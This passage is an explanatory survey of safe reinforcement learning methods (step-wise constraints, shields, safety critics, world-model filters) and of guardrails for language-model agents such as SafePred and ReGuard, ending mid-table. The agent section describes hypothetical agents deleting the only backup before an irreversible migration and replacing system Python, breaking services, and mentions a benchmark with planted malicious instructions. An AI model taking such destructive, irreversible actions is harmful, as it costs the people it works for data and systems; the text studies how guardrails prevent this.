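Accepted risk can't accumulate if the rule accepts none. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give each state $s$ a cost $c(s)$ between 0 and 1 and call the state unsafe if the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$. They then add up the excess over all steps of all episodes:

$$\sum_{\text{episodes}}\ \sum_{\text{steps}} \max\big(c(s) - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

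Because no term is negative, a safe step can't compensate for an unsafe one. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an agent passes through states with costs of 0.9 and 0.1. The average cost is 0.5, so the agent would satisfy a limit on the average, but under the step-wise rule the first step counts as a violation of 0.4 whatever happens at the second.

The agent must therefore avoid dangerous states as well as unsafe ones, and Xiong and colleagues find them with the same backward passes that compute the safe set in a worst-case game. Their agent doesn't know the environment in advance. It treats every action as safe at first, then corrects this as it observes where actions lead. Violations are unavoidable during learning, but with $S$ states and $T$ steps, their total grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{ST}$, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't depend on $T$. The average violation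 per step therefore falls towards zero. Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $S$ and $T$ in general. If all unsafe states exceed the threshold by a clear margin, the total eventually almost stops growing.

These results assume that at least one policy avoids unsafe states with certainty. The car with unreliable brakes has no such policy at $(5,3)$. In states where the algorithm finds no completely safe action, it ignores safety and maximises reward. At $(5,3)$ it would therefore treat braking, which has an 11.8% risk of a crash, the same as coasting, which always ends in one. Step-wise constraints suit environments where the agent can avoid all violations once it knows enough, but they don't help it choose between risks when some risk is unavoidable.

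### Certificates for long-term probability

The barrier functions of the previous section guarantee long-term safety with a check on the present moment, but they assume bounded disturbances. Many models of physical systems include Gaussian noise, which can produce a disturbance of any size. A controller can then meet the barrier condition only with high probability at each moment, and the small chances of failure add up over time.

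Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, apply the barrier condition to a probability instead of the state. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the system, starting from state $x$, stays safe for the next $T$ seconds, and let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable risk. The controller must choose an input for which

$$\text{expected rate of change of } F \ \geq\ -\alpha\,\big(F(x) - (1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

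where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. As with an ordinary barrier function, $F$ may fall on average only while it is above its limit, here $1-\varepsilon$. Below that, it has to rise. If $F$ starts above $1-\varepsilon$ and the controller meets the condition at all times, then the average of $F$ over all possible runs never drops below $1-\varepsilon$. To see why, average both sides of the condition over all runs. Whenever the average of $F$ reaches $1-\varepsilon$, the right-hand side is 0, so the average can't fall any further.

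The condition is linear in the control input, so a computer can enforce it with the same kind of quadratic program used for an ordinary barrier function. The controller checks only the present moment because $F$ already accounts for the future. A program has to estimate $F$ beforehand by simulating many runs or working backwards from the end of the horizon.

The guarantee covers each stretch of $T$ seconds, not the whole run. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $T = 10$, the chance of a violation in any given ten seconds is at most 10%. But some runs may fail in the first ten seconds and others in the next ten, so the chance of a violation over a longer run can be higher.

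Wang and colleagues compared their controller with three methods that constrain only the immediate future. In the test system, noise pushes a single number $x$ up and down, and $x$ starts at 3 and must stay at or above 1. Each method took the riskiest input that its condition allowed. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the new controller kept the average probability of safety close to 0.9. The other methods did not keep it high, at least with the settings used.

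In a second test, the control input stops working once $x$ falls to 1.5, and the system then tends to drift down into the unsafe region. States between 1 and 1.5 are not violations, but the system can recover from them only if noise happens to push $x$ back up. The three other methods let $x$ enter this range, and their average probability of safety fell to 0, while the new controller kept its average at about 0.8.

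That is much better than 0 but below the 0.9 that the theorem would guarantee, probably because the theorem requires the controller to meet its condition at all times. The controller can't do this inside the trap, where inputs have no effect. It can steer away from the trap while its inputs still work, but noise can push the system in anyway.

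## Learned shields and incomplete knowledge of the environment

A shield can steer an agent away from irrecoverable states only if it can identify them. Most of the shields discussed so far do this with a model that the designer supplies or a fallback policy that the designer trusts. Without either, a shield has to learn from data which states are dangerous. Irrecoverable states are the hardest to learn about because no violation occurs when the agent enters one.

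### What a learned shield needs

Suppose an agent on the road to the wall knows nothing about cars. It keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, and treats every action as safe until it has seen otherwise. It has to crash three times at $(0,2)$, once for each action, to discover that the state is irrecoverable. At $(2,3)$, coasting and accelerating each cause a crash, and braking leads to $(0,2)$, so the agent needs five crashes to rule out $(2,3)$. Ruling out $(1,4)$ takes three more. The agent therefore needs at least eight crashes to learn that braking is the only safe action at $(5,3)$. The exact algorithm works this out from the model without any crashes.

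A better learning rule can't remove this problem. Before the agent has tried an action, its experience can't show whether the action is harmless or makes a crash unavoidable. Next-step labels can't distinguish these cases either, which was the argument against greedy shields. A shield that refused every untried action would never let the agent move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) likewise notes that agents without a shield have to take a bad action before they can learn that it is bad.

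So a learned shield must rely on records of failures that happened elsewhere (such as in a simulator), a model in which the agent can fail without doing damage, or an assumption about how unvisited states relate to visited ones. Neural networks implicitly rely on such an assumption, because they tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. After a crash at $(0,2)$, a network may also raise its risk estimate for $(1,3)$, which is irrecoverable too. But $(2,3)$ and $(3,3)$ are just as similar to each other, and a car can still stop from $(3,3)$ but not from $(2,3)$.

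### How a safety critic learns

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely a violation is after a given action. One common way to train it resembles the way agents learn about rewards. Let $Q_c(s,a)$ be the critic's estimate for action $a$ in state $s$. Each time the data show that $a$ led from $s$ to $s'$, the training algorithm moves the estimate towards

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' \text{ is a violation state} \\ \gamma \min_{a'} Q_c(s',a') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

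On the road to the wall, every action at $(0,2)$ eventually gets an estimate of 1. Braking at $(2,3)$ then gets $\gamma$, and coasting at $(5,3)$ gets $\gamma^2$. Each round of updates propagates these estimates one step further back, as a pass of the exact algorithm does, but only along transitions in the data.

The minimum in this formula is unreliable where data are sparse. Suppose the data contain no example of braking at $(2,3)$. The critic's estimate for that action is then a guess, and if it is too low, the minimum selects it. This makes the state look safe, and the error propagates back to $(5,3)$.

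Other critics replace the minimum with the estimate for the action that the agent's current policy would take. They estimate whether the agent will commit a violation if it keeps following that policy, rather than whether it could avoid one. For a reckless driver, such a critic gives a high estimate at $(5,3)$ even for braking. It can be overcautious early in training, and it must be updated as the policy changes.

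The discount factor also limits how many steps ahead a safety critic can detect a violation. Thomas and colleagues compared their method with several that use safety critics. After tuning, the critics had discount factors of 0.5 or 0.6, and an action counted as too risky if its estimated risk exceeded a threshold between 0.2 and 0.4. With a factor of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.3, a violation that is certain to occur on the third step scores $0.6^2 = 0.36$, above the threshold, but one on the fourth step scores only 0.22. On all four tasks, the critics could detect a certain violation no more than about four steps ahead.

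### A reward that doesn't fade

In 2024, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, proposed a reward that cancels the effect of discounting. Their critic learns from a separate safety reward that has nothing to do with the agent's task. At each safe step, the reward is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the distance from the unsafe region. An agent that enters the unsafe region at step $t$ receives

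$$-\frac{1}{\gamma^t(1-\gamma)}$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and an agent commits a violation after 100 steps. A fixed penalty of 100 would be discounted to only 37, while the discounted rewards collected before the violation could add up to 63. An irrecoverable state could then have a positive value, like a safe one. Under the new rule, the penalty at step 100 is 273, which is discounted to 100, and the rewards collected beforehand always add up to less than that. Every safe state therefore has a positive optimal value and every irrecoverable state a negative one, however long the delay.

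The filter lets the agent's action through if its value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise replaces it with the highest-valued action. Sue and colleagues prove that, with exact values and a threshold of 0, the system never leaves the safe set. Episodes need a maximum length because the penalty grows without limit and would reach 2.3 million at step 1,000. If a violation is 500 steps away, the state's value may be as high as $-0.66$, while values for safe states extend to almost 100. A small error in the critic would make that negative value positive.

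In practice, Sue and colleagues raise the threshold until the filter is cautious enough. They tested it on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer, with a forbidden circle between it and its goal. The table gives averages over ten runs:

| Method | Return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 85.5% |
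| Safety filter | 7.1 | 100% |
| Lagrangian relaxation, which limits expected cost | 2.8 | 100% |
| Large penalty for violations | −2.1 | 100% |

The filter earned the highest return of the three methods that were always safe. But its threshold of 67.38 came from a parameter search, so the theorem for a threshold of 0 doesn't explain the result. The filter also worked for four agents that had not trained with it. Three, including one that acted at random, had no violations, and the fourth was safe in 98.8% of episodes.

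A harder test used a silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats the wires inside it. The filter had to keep the limb within 30 degrees of vertical. It learned in a simulator that was built from recorded movements and was typically off by about 15 degrees, half that limit. The real limb stayed within bounds only when the threshold was set to 90, which made the filter very conservative. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't hold for an imperfect critic, and that the system may deadlock when safety and the task conflict strongly.

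### Penalties inside a learned model

Thomas and colleagues let the agent make many of its mistakes in a learned model. Their formula for the penalty $C$, given in the section on lookahead, assumes that the model is correct. To allow for errors, they consider a model that predicts a set of possible next states, and call it calibrated if the set always contains the true one. The agent values each action by the worst state in its set:

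$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')$$

where $\hat T(s,a)$ is the predicted set and violations carry the penalty. The theorem states that if some action has a value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, then the action with the highest value is safe. The bound is what an agent would earn by collecting the lowest reward forever. The penalty is large enough to push every unsafe action below it, even under the true dynamics, and the pessimistic value can only be lower still.

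In regions where the model has little data, its sets must be large to guarantee that they contain the true state. The worst state in a large set is usually bad, so no action reaches the bound and the theorem gives no guarantee. Thomas and colleagues expect the theorem to be useful mainly in states like those the agent has already visited.

The practical algorithm departs from the theorem. It trains several neural networks on the same data and averages their predictions instead of using the worst one, because using the worst one made the agent too cautious to explore. The agent alternates between acting in the real environment and learning from simulated 10-step futures that start in states it has actually visited. Simulated steps supply 90% of the data for each update. The algorithm also recalculates $C$ as it observes new rewards.

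Thomas and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. A violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The standard tasks reward robots for staying upright, and they removed this bonus so that the reward wouldn't already encourage safety. Over five runs per task, they report returns similar to or better than those of four model-free methods, with "a fraction of the violations". An otherwise similar model-based method without the penalty learned about as quickly but had more violations. Larger penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning.

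Part of the advantage may come from the competitors' settings, since their critics covered only a few steps ahead while the simulated futures covered ten. The comparison also doesn't show that the agent avoids violations altogether. The agent learned from its own failures as well as simulated ones, and it had no shield to stop it when the model was wrong.

### Approximate model-based shielding

A shield can also use a learned model to simulate the agent's future before each action. Latent shielding, an early version of this idea, simulated 15 steps ahead. In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli added safety critics to extend the lookahead and called the result approximate model-based shielding.

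Their agent learns Atari games from screen images. A world model, here a neural network system called DreamerV3, compresses the history of images and actions into a short list of numbers, the latent state. It then learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and the cost, which is $C$ for a violation and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to supply the rules of motion, but someone has to provide labels that say which states are violations. Before each action, the shield

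1. starts from the current latent state and simulates the agent's proposed action,
2. continues for 15 steps in total with actions from the agent's own policy, and repeats this to get 512 possible futures,
3. adds up the predicted costs of each future, plus the critic's estimate of the costs that follow its last state, to cover a horizon of 30 steps,
4. lets the action through if at least 99% of the futures pass the safety check, and
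5. otherwise takes an action from a fallback policy.

The fallback policy learns in the world model by minimising costs and ignoring rewards. At least 99% of the 512 futures must pass the check, so up to five may fail. The 99% threshold is a target of 90% plus an allowance of 9 percentage points for estimation error.

In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, an earlier version of the work, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) point out that a critic can learn the cost of the cells on the conveyor belt itself, not only the cost of the acid at its end. The robot can then avoid the belt without looking ahead as far as the acid, but the critic still has to learn from failures in which the belt leads to acid.

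Some details make the shield less cautious than one would expect from the 99%. To avoid being too conservative, it uses the lower of two critics' cost estimates. Each critic also estimates an average cost, which makes it better suited to detecting near-certain violations than moderate risks. In the earlier version, with a discount factor of 0.999, a simulated future failed the check only if its total cost reached about 97% of $C$. A future ending in a state from which the agent would commit a violation half the time would have a total of about half of $C$, so it would pass. The shield also doesn't check the fallback's action, whereas Bastani's shield switches to a fallback only along a path it has already verified.

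### What the bounds require

Goodall and Belardinelli prove how accurate the simulated estimate is. Suppose the shield wants to know the probability of a violation within $n$ steps to within $\epsilon$, and the estimate may be wrong with probability at most $\delta$. With a perfect model, it needs

$$m \geq \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

simulated futures. With a learned model, it needs four times as many, and the model's error at each step must be at most $\epsilon/n$. (The error is the total variation distance, which measures how much probability two distributions place differently.)

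For an error of 0.05 and 99% confidence, this means simulating about 1,060 futures with a perfect model and about 4,240 with a learned one. Over 15 steps, the learned model's error per step must stay below about 0.0033. Simulating more futures only takes more computing time, but the limit on the model's error is much harder to meet.

Another theorem bounds the number of trials needed in the simplest case, where the agent counts how often each action led to each next state. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.0033 with 99% confidence takes about 12 million trials of every relevant action in a given state. This is a worst-case bound, so far fewer trials may be enough in practice, but each agent in the Atari experiments had only 10 million steps for an entire game.

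With the Atari settings of 512 futures and an error of 0.09, the bound for a learned model gives a confidence of only about 75%. Reaching 99% would take about 1,310 futures. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption about the model's error quite strong, but suggest it may only need to hold in states that matter for safety. They also say the method offers few guarantees early in training, when the agent, the world model, the critics and the fallback policy all start from scratch.

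### Results in five Atari games

The table gives the total number of violations and the best episode score for DreamerV3 with and without the shield. The last column is for a version of DreamerV3 that learns with an adjustable penalty instead of a shield.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield | Violations, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
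| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 | 16,802 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 | 359,018 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 | 174,217 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 | 567,559 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 | 64,679 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by between 21% in Enduro and 97% in KungFuMaster, without lowering scores. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that safety and reward happened to go together in these games, and note that they might not always. In Enduro, two older algorithms without a world model or shield had fewer violations than the shielded agent.

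Thousands of violations remained even in the best case. In Seaquest, the exact shield of Alshiekh and colleagues had prevented every violation of the surfacing rules. But it used a model of depth, oxygen and divers, and its rules didn't cover being hit by enemies.

Each result also comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the differences. In the earlier version, which used an older world model, the shield cut violations in Seaquest from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040 instead of rising thirtyfold. The shield reduced violations in every test, so the evidence that it improves safety is fairly convincing, but its effect on scores is much less certain. Later work by the same group, using Gaussian processes, again assumes a trusted fallback policy, which provides a guarantee for the whole run.

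### When the agent can't see the state

A correct model of the environment isn't enough if the agent doesn't know which state it is in. Suppose the car's distance sensor reads 5 but its speedometer is broken, so the speed could be 2 or 3. Coasting is safe at $(5,2)$ but leads to a crash at $(5,3)$. The shield should allow only braking, which is safe in both states. Braking also reveals what the speed was, because the car ends up 4 cells from the wall if it was 2 and 3 cells away if it was 3.

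Carr and colleagues build shields that work this way. The shield tracks every state the agent might be in, given its observations and actions so far. It allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some strategy is certain to satisfy the rule from the new set of possible states. They use the result that the probabilities of the states in a set don't matter here, since a strategy that is certain to succeed has to work from every state in the set.

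The model can therefore leave out the probabilities. If the rule only forbids certain states, the model must contain every transition that can occur, and extra ones only make the shield more cautious. If the rule also requires the agent to reach a goal, the model must contain only the transitions that can occur and all of them, since the agent's only route to the goal in the model might otherwise use a transition that doesn't exist.

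They tested this on six small grid tasks with the REINFORCE algorithm. The table gives the number of episodes out of 5,000 that had a violation, averaged over the tasks. In the last two rows, the shield was fully active for only the first 1,000 episodes.

| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
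| Faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent committed a violation in 63% of training episodes. Telling the agent which states it might be in helped it learn but didn't make it safe, because this information concerns the past and not the future. Gradually removing the shield still left a few violations but worked far better than removing it all at once, presumably because the agent experienced the consequences of a few unsafe actions while the shield still blocked most others.

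In one task, an agent has to reach a goal without meeting a moving robot that it can't always see. At one point, the shield blocks moves to the south and east, and the agent scans its surroundings instead, which narrows down where the robot could be. The shield made little difference to the reward in this task, since most of the collisions it prevented were unlikely anyway.

The drawback is that the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states. The taxiway model of Scarbro and colleagues has only 15 states, but they form 32,767 sets. Carr and colleagues computed each shield within a few minutes, but their grids were small.

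### Bounding the errors of a camera

Carr and colleagues' method requires knowing which observations each state can produce, and nobody can write that down for a camera. Scarbro and colleagues instead use conformal sets (described in the section on lookahead), which contain the aircraft's true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

That probability holds only if new pictures resemble the ones used for calibration. An action that the shield approves is then over the risk limit at most 5% of the time. But the errors add up over a run. If they were independent, the chance that all 30 sets in a run contained the true state would be only about 21% at the 95% setting, and 86% at 99.5%. (A miss doesn't have to cause a violation, since the action may be safe anyway.)

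The condition that new pictures resemble the old ones is hard to meet because the shield changes where the aircraft goes. Scarbro and colleagues trained and calibrated on pictures from random positions along the taxiway, but a shielded aircraft may visit some positions much more often than others. They propose collecting new pictures with the shield running, recalibrating, and repeating the process. They haven't yet proved that this works, and their formula for the total risk over a run applies only to agents that always perceive the state correctly.

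Their shield also evaluates each action as though perception will be perfect from the next step on. It can therefore allow an action that takes the aircraft to a place where the camera can't distinguish too far left from too far right, and no single action is safe in both cases. Carr and colleagues' shield avoids such situations because it looks ahead over sets of states instead of individual states.

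### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Since 2025, much of the work on learned safety filters has focused on errors in the world model. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes how these errors mislead a filter trained on a fixed dataset. During training, the safety policy tries actions that the data barely cover. The world model predicts outcomes that the data don't support, and the policy learns to exploit the favourable ones, so it overestimates how safe it is. For example, if no recorded car ever braked at $(2,3)$, the model might wrongly predict that braking there stops the car at once.

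One remedy is to treat unfamiliar states as unsafe. UNISafe, a 2025 method, identifies such states by training several models and measuring how much their predictions disagree. *Modeling Latent Disturbances* applies the same idea by adding uncertainty to the safety margin. It also trains the filter against small disturbances to the model's predictions, with penalties that keep the disturbances plausible.

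*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the filter while the agent is running. At each step, it compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one inferred from the new observation. Larger errors produce a larger set of plausible latent states, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in the set. The filter therefore interferes little when the model has been accurate. The method, called adaptive conformal inference, also appears in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026). Because it responds only to errors that have already occurred, it may not help if the first large error is fatal.

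A larger set can't restore information missing from the latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish states only by the information the encoder keeps. If the encoder records the car's distance but drops its speed, $(2,1)$ and $(2,3)$ look identical. The filter must either block both, which is overcautious, or allow both, which is unsafe. The paper measures how much caution a filter needs because of this missing information and compares three designs. The first adds a safety classifier to a finished world model, the second includes safety labels in the world model's training, and the third trains a separate encoder on the labels alone.

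Blocking everything unfamiliar has an obvious cost, since the agent can't learn about states it never visits. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the familiar region grow. Their method starts with some data from the environment and a definition of failure. It then repeats three steps:

1. It trains several models on the data so far and treats their predictions as reliable wherever they agree closely enough.
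2. It trains a safety filter inside these models to avoid both failures and unreliable predictions.
3. It lets the agent learn with the filter on, and adds the new experience to the data.

As the data grow, the models become reliable in more places and the filter relaxes. The filter earns 1 for every step that is both safe and predictable, and when it fails, it receives $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and the episode ends. Its value $Q$ then gives a lower bound on the expected number of steps until failure:

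$$\log_\gamma \frac{1 - Q(1-\gamma)}{2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value of 0 means at least 69 steps on average, and a value of 50 means at least 138. The bound holds for the models, but it applies to the real environment only where the models are accurate.

In simulations of a walking robot and a cart that balances a pole, Eisele and colleagues report at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than established safe-learning methods, with equal or better performance. The initial data give the method its first familiar region, so the agent doesn't have to discover every danger by failing. But the designer has to trust that the models' predictions will differ where they are wrong. If all the models make the same mistake about braking at $(2,3)$, the filter will treat that state as both familiar and safe.

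## Guardrails for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and reads the results as text. Developers often add a guardrail, which checks the agent's proposed actions or outputs and blocks those that break a rule. Like a greedy shield, a guardrail that judges each action separately can allow an action that breaks no rule itself but makes a later violation unavoidable. The remedies for greedy shields are harder to apply to agents, because nobody can list all of an agent's states or predict exactly what its actions will do.

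### A deleted backup

Suppose a company asks an agent to free disk space on a server and move the customer database to a new format. The migration discards any record that doesn't fit the new format, and nobody can undo it. The company has a rule that it must always be able to restore the original records.

The agent deletes a large old file that happens to be the only backup. This doesn't break the rule, because the original records are still in the live database. Then the agent runs the migration, and the entries it discards can't be recovered. A guardrail that checks only the two commands could reasonably allow both, since deleting an old file frees space and the company asked for the migration.

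Whether the deletion was already fatal depends on how the migration starts:

| How the migration starts | Options after the deletion | State after the deletion | What the guardrail needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent runs it | Make a new backup first, or don't migrate | Recoverable | A record that no backup exists |
| Automatically in one hour, with no way to cancel it, while a new backup takes three hours | None | Irrecoverable | A forecast of the loss before the deletion |

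In the first case, the guardrail can wait and block the migration when the agent proposes it. This is still a one-step check, but it needs memory, like the automaton that counts how long a valve has been closed. In the second case, memory doesn't help, because the deletion itself makes the loss unavoidable. If the agent takes one action per minute, the delay is about 60 steps, so even a guardrail that looks ten steps ahead would approve the deletion.

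*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls a guardrail reactive if it assesses only the current state and the proposed action. It describes an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python to get a project running. The project then works, but system services that depended on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

### What doesn't carry over

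Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue that guardrails should borrow reachability analysis from robotics. This means working out which states an action could lead to later, and rejecting the action if a violation becomes possible in any of them. They criticise step-by-step guardrails as myopic and point out that detecting violations is not the same as preventing them. Their guardrail would allow only actions that lead to a safe state however the user replies and whatever else happens outside the agent's control.

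This is the same one-step check that an exact shield uses, so whether the guardrail is as strong as an exact shield depends on which states count as safe. Ramnauth and colleagues count those that are acceptable under the rules. If these include a state where the server has no backup an hour before the migration, their guardrail is a greedy shield. Their aim is to keep the agent in safe states forever, which requires excluding every state from which the agent can't guarantee it will stay safe. Four things make this difficult.

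**There is no agreed state space.** A distance and a speed describe the car completely, but Ramnauth and colleagues' state for a language-model agent includes the conversation so far, the model's internal representations and the condition of every tool. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the state to a list of yes-or-no facts that experts choose, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. A list of $n$ facts gives at most $2^n$ states. The code to extract the facts was about 200 lines for household tasks and 250 for driving. But if the experts leave out a fact, such as whether a backup exists, the monitor can't distinguish states that differ only in that fact.

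Because there is no exact model, ProbGuard estimates from recorded runs how often each state follows another, and intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. The estimates reflect what the agent usually does rather than everything it could do, so a low probability may mean that the agent is reckless, even if it could still avoid a violation. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also used only 30 runs per driving scenario, well below the number their accuracy guarantee requires.

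**People write the rules in ordinary language.** A program can check whether $d$ is negative, but the rule "don't lose customer data" doesn't specify whether a misspelled street name counts as data. Chen and colleagues use a language model to turn safety documents into a list of rules and report that vague rules lead to poor risk predictions.

**Refusing to act can be unsafe.** Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If a guardrail halts the robot on the front porch, it will break the rule by staying there. In their household tests, adding a warning to the agent's instructions cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept task completion at 80.4% of its level without a monitor. Halting the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but reduced task completion more.

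Ramnauth and colleagues have used their own guardrail in small talk, autism therapy at home and de-escalation in schools. A second component checks each reply and can have it regenerated or replace it with a prepared fallback. They propose that this component should also simulate the next few turns of the conversation and reject replies that would make a violation unavoidable, but they haven't tested this. They say the system offers no absolute guarantees because it relies on approximate measures of qualities such as empathy.

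### A learned safety filter

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) tests the control-theory approach most directly. Its guardrail, ReGuard, learns from text a reachability value for each action, which estimates how close the agent will come to a violation if it acts as safely as possible afterwards. Later safety margins count for less than earlier ones, which lets standard learning algorithms find the values. ReGuard allows any action with a positive value and replaces any other with a recovery action of its own, chosen to keep future safety margins high.

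Pandya and colleagues trained the guardrail, ReGuard, in simulators, starting from a small language model with about a billion parameters. In one simulator, an agent has to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget and can remove only five items before checkout. Suppose the cart holds five items at $30 and five at $8. Removing the expensive items leaves $40. If the agent removes a cheap item first, the lowest total it can reach is $62, so it can no longer meet the budget even though it has four removals left. ReGuard and GPT-4o, a much larger model without special training, each succeeded with seven of the eight carts tested, while the original small model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the models reliably.

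In the second simulator, the agent reads a text description of a road and steers left, right or straight on between obstacles. Each system in the table steered at every step.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter that knows the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained on single actions, judged by that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
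| Model trained on single actions, judged by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The second and fourth rows used the same kind of training but different judges. Scoring one action at a time works well if the score accounts for what happens later, as with a greedy check that also counts irrecoverable states as violations. The GPT models were not trained for the task, and newer models might do better.

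Pandya and colleagues then let three other language models drive, with the guardrails intervening only when they detected danger. For comparison, they trained a monitor to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. Using the model from the second row as this monitor's fallback policy didn't substantially improve the success rate. That model had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered throughout, but the monitor handed over control too late for it to recover. ReGuard reached the goal more often with all three drivers. A version of the monitor that simply stopped the car had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash, and a real car can't stop instantly.

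ReGuard flagged only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy could not save the car. Pandya and colleagues attribute this to ReGuard overestimating how well the recovery policy works.

In another test, the guardrail advised a simulated driver played by another language model. With this advice, the driver reached the goal in 64.2% of runs, compared with 44.9% without it. When the driver listened only to urgent advice, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The exact filter supplied the correct action in these tests, so the results mostly reflect how well the guardrail phrased its advice.

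The method learns one fixed safety rule and needs a simulator that reliably reports whether each run ended safely. For the company's server, the simulator would have to include the scheduled migration and the time a backup takes. Few agents that work on ordinary computers have such a simulator.

### Predictions in words

SafePred replaces the simulator with a language model's general knowledge. For each action the agent proposes, the guardrail

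1. gives a language model the task, the current screen, the recent steps, the agent's plan and the safety rules,
2. has it describe the immediate result and the likely long-term effect, and list any rules the action would break,
3. converts the broken rules into a risk score and lets the action through if the score is at most a threshold $\tau$, and
4. otherwise sends the agent an explanation, so that it can revise its plan and propose another action.

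SafePred makes its long-term prediction in a single judgement. Chen and colleagues avoid step-by-step simulation because they consider it unreliable in a changing environment. SafePred therefore resembles a safety critic more than an $H$-step shield, and it doesn't search for a sequence of actions that would keep the agent safe.

The tests of SafePred used GPT-4o as the agent on two benchmarks: OS-Harm, which contains desktop tasks, and WASP, which contains web tasks with planted malicious instructions. HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail, used the same language model as SafePred.

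| Test | Measure | No guardrail | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | Tasks without a rule violation | 87.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| OS-Harm | Tasks completed | 22.0% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP | Tasks without a rule violation | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP | Tasks completed | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

Much of this improvement concerns immediate risks. Chen and colleagues class 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these tasks both without a guardrail and with HarmonyGuard, and in all 44 with SafePred. Chen and colleagues also report that the agent completed 35.0% of the long-term tasks with SafePred, but this is the figure for the whole benchmark, and 35.0% of 44 isn't a whole number. Their other results imply that it completed 11, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

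When they removed the long-term prediction, the results on these tasks fell back to almost exactly the level without a guardrail. This suggests that the prediction caused the gain, but three tasks are weak evidence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed harms. SafePred also nearly doubled the number of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and roughly tripled the time per task.

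### Advisory and binding predictions

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails modelled on SafePred more thoroughly. They compared three arrangements:

- With no prediction, the agent acts on its own judgement.
- With advisory predictions, the agent can consult a predictor before acting but may ignore it.
- With binding predictions, a guardrail checks each eligible action, blocks it if the predicted risk is too high, and checks every revised action again.

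In the main test, four language models each served as both agent and predictor. The first environment, HarnessAudit, consists of office work such as filing reports and handling complaints. The safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the agent oversteps limits on tools, files or information. The completion score gives partial credit.

| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: advisory | Safety: binding | Completion: none | Completion: advisory | Completion: binding |
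|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

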